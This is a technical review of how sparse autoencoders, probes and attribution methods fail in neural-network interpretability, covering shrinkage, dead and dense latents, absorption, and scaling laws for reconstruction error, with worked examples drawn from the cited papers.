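# Which Failures of Interpretability Tools Shrink with Better Training, and Which Persist

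## The three tools and the three ways they can fail

Interpretability researchers examine the intermediate numbers that a trained neural network computes, and try to explain from them how it arrives at its outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the algorithm it produces, so nobody can look up what a given part of the model does. Researchers use three kinds of tool to find out. Sparse dictionaries break the network's internal state into parts. Probes test whether that state contains information about a property chosen in advance. Attribution methods divide responsibility for an output among the inputs or internal parts that led to it.

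All of these tools make errors, many of which their users have catalogued. Whether more or better training will remove an error depends on its cause.

### More features than dimensions

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called the activation, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property that the network represents in that space, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature as having a direction, and the activation as the sum of the directions of all the features present, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

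Features often don't have a neuron (a single entry in the list) to themselves, which makes interpretation harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles, so reading off one feature also picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

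Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a simple example. Three arrows of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents a feature that can be zero or positive. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is the first arrow. Measuring the activation along each arrow gives 1, −½ and −½. A readout that sets negative values to zero (ReLU) turns this into 1, 0, 0, which is correct. With features 1 and 2 both present at strength 1, the same readout gives ½, ½, 0, so it recovers the right features at half their strength. When all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is present.

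The scheme is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored the extra ones too, despite the interference. With enough sparsity, the directions form regular shapes such as pentagons. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this regularity as probably partly a quirk of the toy set-up. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carried over to large networks.

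### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the feature directions without a list of the features. It is a small second network, which researchers train on activations collected from the first. In the version that Bricken and colleagues built, an encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets the negative ones to zero. This yields the code z, with one number for each unit of the SAE. These units go by the name of latents, and on any one token most of them should be at zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent has a direction d of length one, and the reconstruction is a constant offset plus the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number in the code:

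x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following quantity, averaged over many activations, as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the activity in the code. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a large λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction, while a small λ does the reverse and may leave the code harder to interpret. Directions must have length one because training could otherwise halve every number in the code and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

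For the three arrows in the plane, a good SAE has three latents, each with its direction along one of the arrows. Given the first arrow, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½ and sets the negatives to zero, and the decoder then outputs the first arrow, apart from a small effect of the penalty on its size. Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs on them with between 512 and 131,072 latents (the SAE's width). Later designs control sparsity in other ways but keep the sequence of encoder, sparse code and decoder. A latent is still a product of the tool, and a low loss does not establish that it matches anything the network uses.

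### Probes and attribution methods

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, labels a set of inputs for it (French or not French, for example), records the network's activation on each input, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier is linear, it computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and the weights define a direction for the property. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, advise treating probes only as a source of hypotheses. A poor score is ambiguous too, because the activations may contain information that a linear probe can't recover. Shi and colleagues store two independent, equally common yes-or-no features in a single dimension, one in the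 positive direction and the other in the negative. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either.

Attribution methods assign each input or internal part a share of responsibility for an output. The most direct method is to change a part and measure the effect on the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model completes "the capital of France is". One internal activation is replaced with its counterpart from the same sentence about Italy, and the effect is how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Because this requires a new run of the network for each part tested, researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the size of the change. This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. If an output is zero until some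 internal value passes 1 and rises steadily after that, the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so the method assigns the value no responsibility even though raising it to 3 would change the output substantially. Attribution graphs apply the same idea to the latents of a dictionary, tracing which latents feed into which others. They also include error nodes, which represent whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

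### Training failures, objective failures and structural limits

A training failure is a flaw that more compute, more data or better optimisation of the same objective removes. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) contains a very small example, with two features at right angles and an SAE with two latents. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never fires. A perfect dictionary exists, but ordinary training stops at this bad one because the gradient is zero. No small change to the working latent helps, and the silent latent receives no signal. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common in their idealised setting. They also tested a known remedy, resetting silent latents during training, on an SAE with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, and it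 gave a lower final loss than the standard run.

There is evidence that a flaw is a training failure if a measure of it keeps falling as people add width or compute, or drops when they optimise the same loss more cleverly. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar when more training data made their latents sharper, though "sharper" was a subjective judgement.

An objective failure is present in the best solution to the training objective, so only changing the objective can remove it. The sparsity penalty can cause such a failure. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by two directions at right angles, and text about a labrador contains both at strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ on that text. A single latent pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with a code of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Given enough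 latents, the dictionary with the lower penalty is therefore one in which the "dog" latent does not fire on labradors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one is firing, unless the two directions coincide. Better optimisation therefore moves an SAE closer to this failure.

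Dorrell also checked the prediction on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text the SAE was trained on, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke the rule. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so the test could have failed. This is about as strong as evidence for an objective failure gets, because the trained tool behaves as a derivation from the loss requires. The evidence still has gaps, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they describe an ideal dictionary whose codes are not limited by an encoder.

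A dictionary can minimize reconstruction error without finding the true features. Tang and colleagues show, using an approximation that holds for very sparse features, that when a dictionary has more latents than there are features, some solutions reach zero loss even though none of their latents matches a true feature. Extra compute cannot make training favor a correct solution over one of these when both have the same loss.

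Whether better training can fix a failure depends on the training objective. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent activates in its place, as in the labrador example. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, absorption occurs at solutions above the minimum loss where training can get stuck, so better optimisation might avoid it. In Dorrell's analysis, absorption is present at the optimum itself. Dorrell's loss includes an explicit sparsity penalty, while Tang and colleagues use squared error alone and leave sparsity to the activation function.

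A structural limit is a flaw that no version of a method can avoid under stated assumptions, and the evidence for it is a proof. The three cancelling arrows are a small example. If "all three features" and "no features" can both occur, they produce the same activation, so no decoder can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues review a larger example, in which one fixed linear map must read off every feature, to within a set error, for every combination of up to k active features. The number of dimensions it needs grows almost as the square of k, however the map is trained. This limit is specific to linear readouts. If the feature directions meet certain conditions, a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each activation can work with a number of dimensions proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

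### Fitted floors and unchecked assumptions

It is hard to tell from a graph whether a dictionary's error has a structural limit. Researchers train dictionaries of several widths, plot the unexplained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses) and fit a curve that levels off at some constant, the floor. Suppose that dictionaries of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 latents leave 30, 20 and 15 per cent unexplained. With n for the width in thousands, the curve 10 + 20/√n passes through all three points and has a floor of 10 per cent. The curve 30/n^¼ has no floor and gives 30, 21.2 and 15 per cent. An error of about one percentage point in the middle measurement would be enough to confuse the two curves, yet at ten million latents they predict 10.2 and 3 per cent.

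The little theory that exists on unlimited width suggests that the error floor is not large. Dorrell shows that when latents are abundant, one optimal solution gives each training activation its own latent, by the same arithmetic that favoured the diagonal for labradors. The error on each activation is then no larger than a threshold set by the penalty weight, and it goes to zero as that weight does. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table of the training data, which nobody would want. Current SAEs are also far from that size, since Bricken and colleagues' widest had about 61,000 training activations for every latent. A real encoder must compute its code in a single pass, so it may also leave an error that no width removes, but showing this would take a separate argument and not just a fitted constant.

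The opposite mistake is to assume that a theorem holds for real models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE at its optimum recovers the true features if two features almost never occur together, there are at least as many latents as features, and no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The three arrows meet the angle condition, but a pentagon doesn't, because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. In a space with n dimensions, at most 2n directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, so the theorem doesn't cover a layer of 512 neurons that holds more than 1,024 features. Other guarantees require a dictionary whose directions overlap little, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether trained SAEs learn such dictionaries. Before we apply any theorem to a real model, including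 a proof that a tool fails, someone has to check the assumptions on that model or prove that the result holds even when they are violated.

### What each kind of failure allows as a forecast

Extending a trend line is sound only for a training failure, and only as far as the curve's shape is known. For an objective failure, the trend may predict improvement when the flaw is getting worse, because a lower loss can bring more of the flaw. Improvement then requires changing the objective, and past gains from scale are a poor guide to when that will happen or how much it will help. Tang and colleagues tried one such change by adding a loss term that ties some latents to directions already known to be right. On synthetic data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, this raised one common SAE design's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent.

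Forecasting whether a structural limit will matter depends on which of its assumptions will fail. More labelled data will not remove the bound on linear readouts, so the useful questions are whether real activations ever contain enough features at once for the bound to matter, and whether researchers can practically use a decoder that it does not cover.

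## Shrunken activations and dead latents

Early SAEs had two flaws that researchers have since largely repaired. Their latents' activations were too small, an effect known as shrinkage, and many latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Both flaws raise reconstruction error, but shrinkage came from the training objective, while dead latents came mostly from the way training ran.

### Why a penalty on size makes values too small

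Suppose an SAE has a single latent whose direction is exactly right, and a feature is present at strength 1. With a penalty weight λ of 0.4, the loss is (1 − z)² + 0.4z, where z is the latent's activation. The correct value, z = 1, gives a loss of 0.4, but the loss is lowest at z = 0.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. A perfectly trained SAE therefore outputs 0.8. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives the general rule. In this notation, a feature of strength g comes out as g − λ/2. At λ = 0.4 every feature loses 0.2, so one at strength 0.5 comes out at 0.3, and one weaker than 0.2 disappears.

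Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In all but the last layer, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original activations. That figure somewhat overstates the shrinkage because even an unbiased reconstruction tends to be shorter than the original if it misses anything, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They instead calculated how much one would have to scale up all the reconstructions to minimise the squared error. Reconstructions from ordinary SAEs needed scaling up, and needed more of it under heavier sparsity penalties.

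Shrinkage is a clear case of an objective failure, because more training on the same loss does not help but changing the loss does. When Wright and Sharkey trained their finished SAEs further on the same loss, the squared error fell by 0.2 per cent. They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same tokens, gave each latent an adjustable multiplier, and trained the multipliers and the decoder without the penalty. The error fell by 8.8 per cent. Replacing real activations with reconstructions makes the language model worse at predicting text, and that damage fell by 24 per cent. They could not simply drop the penalty for the whole SAE, because far more latents fired whenever they trained the encoder without it.

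### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The encoder in an ordinary SAE determines which latents are active and estimates their values. The penalty helps with the first task but makes the estimates worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE, which separates the two tasks. For each latent, a gate computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. A second calculation estimates the latent's value, and the encoder multiplies the two results. Both calculations use the same direction for each latent and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds few parameters.

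The penalty applies only to the gate's weighted sum, before the gate turns it into 0 or 1. On its own, this penalty would keep the gate shut, and the reconstruction error can't correct that because a step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. The loss therefore includes an extra term that penalises the error when the positive gate sums alone are used to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This term adds about 50 per cent to the compute for each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that had 50 per cent more latents. The Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction, and their outputs no longer needed scaling up.

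*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) simplified the encoder further. Suppose a latent reads 1 when its feature is present, and interference makes it read 0.2 when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU passes on the false 0.2. Lowering the offset by 0.2 removes it but also reduces the 1 to 0.8. The JumpReLU encoder gives each latent a threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.3, the 0.2 becomes 0 and the 1 stays at 1.

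They also replaced the penalty on size with a fixed penalty for each active latent, regardless of its value. In the one-latent example, a penalty of 0.04 makes a feature worth representing only if its strength g exceeds 0.2, since omitting it adds g² to the reconstruction error. The cut-off is the same as before, but a feature of strength 0.5 is now represented at 0.5. This objective removes shrinkage but keeps the trade-off that caused it, so weak features still disappear.

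The thresholds are hard to train because, on almost any single activation, a tiny change in a threshold doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because a few readings cross the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* estimates the gradient of this average loss from the readings that fall within a narrow window around each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs with the same number of active latents.

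### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, and the main loss is just the squared error. To test for shrinkage, they held the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the values that gave the smallest error. For ReLU SAEs, these values were on average larger than the encoder's, but TopK SAEs showed no such bias.

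TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token's activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with encoder readings of 5, 4 and 3 on the first and 2, 1 and 0.5 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

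In tests of BatchTopK, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, and reconstruction was better than with TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a smaller reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, with 16 latents per token. All the SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use BatchTopK for training and a threshold afterwards.

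These designs improved more than the size of the values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions and corrected only its values. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE, so the old penalty had evidently also led to worse directions. These improvements don't establish that the newer latents are easier to understand. In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents, and their ratings showed no clear difference between Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

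Some underestimation may also remain because interference from other features makes an encoder's readings noisy, and a least-squares fit gives noisy readings less weight. Wright and Sharkey suspect that this lowers the values of rare features in particular. Changing the penalty would not fix this, because the penalty does not cause it. The overall scaling test would not detect it either, because training on squared error alone pushes the scaling factor towards 1 even when the readings are noisy.

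### Latents that never fire

As in Tang and colleagues' two-latent example, a latent that stops firing tends not to start again. Wider dictionaries make this more likely. If 32 out of 2 million latents are active on each token, the average latent fires once in 62,500 tokens, and one that starts with an unhelpful direction may never be among the 32. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without firing. When they took no countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the latents were dead in a dictionary of 2 million for GPT-2 small. They also cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive.

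Their remedy has two main parts. They start each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that it responds to activations it can help to reconstruct. They also add an auxiliary loss that, at each step, trains the 512 dead latents with the highest readings to reconstruct what the SAE's reconstruction missed. This gives those latents a gradient towards something useful. The loss has a small weight, typically 1/32, and adds about 10 per cent to the computation.

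With these measures, the largest dictionary, built for GPT-4, still had more than a million dead latents, or 7 per cent of its 16 million. The 90 per cent figure comes from a different dictionary for a different model, so comparing the two figures doesn't directly measure the remedy's effect. Better evidence comes from the GPT-2 runs, in which the auxiliary loss eliminated almost all dead latents by the end of training. The count of dead latents may leave out some that are of little use, since a latent that fires only once in nine million tokens counts as alive.

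Other designs need such measures less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 latents without using an auxiliary loss or resetting dead latents, and few of the latents ended up dead.

These shares of dead latents all come from 2024 recipes and may not match the share in a current dictionary. Recent recipes still include precautions against dead latents. Gemma Scope 2 is an open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, some with about a million latents. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report initializing each encoder as the transpose of its decoder. The BatchTopK dictionary in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) has only 1,024 latents, but its training still resets inactive ones every ten passes through the data.

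Dead latents were mostly a training failure. Gao and colleagues found that initialising the encoder parallel to the decoder substantially reduced the reconstruction error. This change leaves the objective the same, so the earlier recipe had not reached the best solution to its own loss. A smaller share of dead latents comes from the objective itself. With the size penalty of 0.4 from the earlier example, a latent for a feature whose strength never exceeds 0.2 never activates at the optimum, so better optimisation will not revive it.

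The repair may also become harder to sustain as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary fully grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. If k stays fixed, going from 131,000 to 16 million latents would then leave the average latent with less than a fifth as many tokens to learn from. They note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the training signal per latent would approach zero.

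### Latents that fire too often

The newer designs have more latents that fire very often, usually called dense latents. In the JumpReLU study, both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80 latents. But 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for eight of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token. One likely reason is that a penalty on activation size discourages latents that are strongly and constantly active, whereas TopK and a fixed penalty per active latent treat them like any other active latent.

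Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents reflect something real in the model. They took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents either, which is evidence that they are not a training failure.

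Some dense latents have identifiable roles. Several track a token's position in the text, which is relevant on every token, so there is no reason to expect them to be sparse. Removing the direction of one pair of latents made the model's predictions more certain, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

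Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues argue that a pair represents a single quantity that can be positive or negative, which one latent can't do because its value is never below zero. Gao and colleagues had seen similar pairs in GPT-2 small and conjectured that they were symptoms of failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling false activity in the other. The removal experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing the shared direction would eliminate the pair either way. Where the signal really is dense, though, the problem is that the training objective assumes sparsity.

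Gemma Scope 2's training adds a penalty on frequent firing to suppress dense latents, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the penalty prevented them from forming. If Sun and colleagues are right, the information those latents would have represented is still in the activations, and the SAE must either spread it over sparser latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* raises the possibility that penalising frequent latents would reduce the advantage of JumpReLU SAEs over Gated ones.

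### Choosing the number of active latents

None of these designs determines how many latents should be active. TopK and BatchTopK users choose k directly. Users of the original JumpReLU loss set a penalty for each active latent and learn only after training how many fire, so reaching a particular number can take several runs. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, and they released dictionaries with targets between 10 and 150.

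Reconstruction error can't determine how many latents should be active, because it generally falls as that number, k, increases. Other measures conflict with each other. When Gao and colleagues raised k, simple text patterns became worse at explaining when latents fired, but individual latents became better at detecting known properties such as sentiment. Most trends reversed when k came close to the number of dimensions. The choice of k also affects which concepts the latents represent, so a poor choice can do harm that none of these repairs addresses.

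## Reconstruction error that remains as dictionaries grow

Better designs lower the error at a given width, but every dictionary so far leaves a substantial share of the activations' variance unexplained. Adding latents reduces that share, but each further reduction takes more latents than the last, and the curves that researchers fit to their results level off well above zero. If those curves are right, a dictionary of any width will fail to capture part of the typical activation.

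### A scaling law for dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on one layer of GPT-4, about five-sixths of the way through the network, and ran each until its error stopped improving. They divided the error by the error of always guessing the average activation, which gives the unexplained share of the variance. One formula fits the results as long as k is small compared with the number of dimensions:

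L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the unexplained variance, n is the number of latents, and k is the number active on each token. The first term is the reducible error. A(k) sets its size, and the exponent α(k) sets how quickly it falls as n grows. B(k) is the floor, which does not depend on n. The fitted values are A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26, α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k and B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085). For two choices of k, the formula gives these shares of unexplained variance:

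| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| Fitted floor | 20% | 18% |

The row for 16 million is a prediction. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of that size, but they lacked the compute to train it until it converged.

The reducible error falls slowly. Halving it takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32, and about 23 times as many at k = 128. Raising k is more effective than adding latents. With 131,000 latents, going from k = 32 to k = 128 lowers the unexplained share from 42 to 34 per cent, while using eight times as many latents at k = 32 lowers it only to 36 per cent. But a larger k means more active latents to interpret on every token, and as k approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial and the formula no longer applies.

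Some of the gain from width also comes from having more latents to choose from, rather than from better directions. Identifying one active latent takes 17 bits in a dictionary of 131,000 latents and 24 bits in a dictionary of 16 million, so the wider dictionary can describe each token in more detail even if it has captured nothing new about the network. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare errors across widths.

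They also compared language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, keeping k at 32. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their exponent was worse, so each doubling of the width reduced the error by less. Fixing k may account for some of this, since a larger model might have more features active on each token. Still, keeping the same error at the same sparsity requires increasing the width with every new generation of models, by a growing amount.

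The remaining error makes the model's predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10 per cent of its compute.

### What the remaining error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models and the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, their fit is

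unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

At 16,384 latents the second term is 0.125, for a total of 0.31. At about one million it is 0.033, for a total of 0.22. Halving the second term takes a dictionary 2^(1/0.317), or about nine, times as wide, so going from one million latents to nine million would lower the total by 1.7 percentage points. If the number of training tokens also had to grow with the 0.65th power of the width, as it did for GPT-4, the training compute would rise by a factor of nearly 40.

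Engels and colleagues then divided the error into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation and a part that it couldn't. Suppose the network has a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, and the dictionary has no latent for it. The error on each token then contains exactly that feature's contribution, which a fixed linear map can calculate by projecting the activation onto the missing direction. A linear map is bad at predicting the encoder's mistakes, such as when a latent narrowly misses its threshold or fires because of interference, because these errors switch on and off.

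They fitted the best linear map from activation to error on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the model, layer and dictionary, and less for wider dictionaries. They call the part that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". Shrinkage accounts for only some of the linear error. If it accounted for all of it, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5.

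At layer 20, and at layer 12 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, only the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part to features that a narrow dictionary lacks and a wider one learns. The total error in their fit levels off above the nonlinear error, so they expect some linear error to remain at any width. The remaining linear error could come from dense components of the activations that no small set of latents can represent.

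Their figures give rough sizes for these parts. With 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, each about 15 or 16 per cent of the activations' variance. Based on the reducible term, absent features accounted for 12.5 per cent, which leaves about 3 per cent for linear error that persists. At a million latents, absent features would account for about 3 per cent and the other two parts would be unchanged, so most of the remaining error would be nonlinear.

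At the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, however, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew wider. The study included too few dictionaries at those layers to support a firm conclusion.

The split may also fail to measure what it is supposed to. Engels and colleagues tested this by treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so that they knew every direction, and adding noise of known size. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the error introduced by the SAE correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to its output. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, where the nonlinear error rose and fell as they removed features instead of staying flat. The split therefore depends on how feature directions are arranged, which nobody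 knows for a real model.

They also trained a new SAE on each kind of error from one dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error consisted mainly of missing features, one would expect a new SAE to explain more than 46 per cent of its variance.

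Wider and narrower dictionaries also reconstructed largely the same tokens badly. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, so a researcher can find out with little compute which tokens a large dictionary will reconstruct badly. Dictionaries for earlier components of the network also explained between 6 and 10 per cent of the error. Being able to predict part of the error is of some use for attribution graphs, whose error nodes contain all of it.

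### How much a better encoder recovers

If encoder mistakes cause the nonlinear error, a better encoder should reduce it. SAE encoders compute a sparse code in a single pass, which is far faster than searching for the best code for each activation, but less accurate. Statisticians call the fast approach amortised inference and the loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

The three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate why there is a gap. If feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the reading along the first arrow is 1. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 2, the reading is 2 − 1, which is also 1. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder computes each latent from its own reading, so it must give the first latent the same value in both cases, although the correct values are 1 and 2. Reading along a different direction doesn't help, because a direction unaffected by features 2 and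 3 would have to be at right angles to both of their arrows, and no direction in the plane is. A method that uses the whole activation can easily distinguish the cases because the two activations point in different directions.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity cannot recover every possible code. The proof assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at least two features can be active at once, and that the directions are arranged so that a separate search for each activation could recover the code. The limit comes from the encoder's structure, and the proof does not cover encoders with more layers. When O'Neill and colleagues added layers to the encoder for GPT-2, the latents became more interpretable.

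The theorem does not give the size of the gap. An encoder can also do well on the combinations of features that occur in practice, even if it fails on others. The theorem concerns the accuracy of the code, not of the reconstruction, which can be good even when the code is wrong.

Better encoding has recovered little of the missing variance. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope decoders and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a search that adds one latent at a time. Each step adds the latent whose direction best matches the remaining error, then adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far. The search stops when it has as many active latents as the original encoder used. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that the search mainly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage,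 since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are still about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. Because the search is greedy, it can miss the best combination of latents, so better encoding may be able to recover somewhat more.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using controlled experiments where they knew the true features. The SAEs failed on combinations of features that differed from those in training. Replacing the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse reconstruction problem separately for each activation, did not fix this because the learned directions themselves were substantially wrong. Given a good dictionary, the problem was solvable at every scale they tried, so they conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary.

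In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) attribute more of the problem to the encoder. They found that making codes sparser usually worsened several problems at once, including absorption, dead latents and dense latents. Replacing some or all of the fast encoding with optimisation for each activation made these problems much less severe. Their evidence is about the quality of the latents, so it does not conflict with the small gain in reconstruction from gradient pursuit.

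Both explanations could be right. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so a limited encoder may lead the decoder to learn directions that suit its limits. Replacing the encoder after training would leave those directions in place, so it would reveal only a small part of the error the encoder caused. A cleaner test would be to train two dictionaries of the same width and sparsity on the same real activations, one with each kind of encoding, and compare their reconstruction errors.

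### Curved and high-dimensional activations

Gao and colleagues derived their law from a single layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extends it to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. Error fell with width at very different rates in different layers, which the paper attributes to the shape of the set of activations each layer produces.

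Activations may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. The surface may also be curved. A few active latents can represent a flat patch exactly, but a curved surface bends away from the patch by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from where they touch. Zaher and colleagues estimated curvature by fitting a flat patch to each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much more of the variance the second patch left unexplained.

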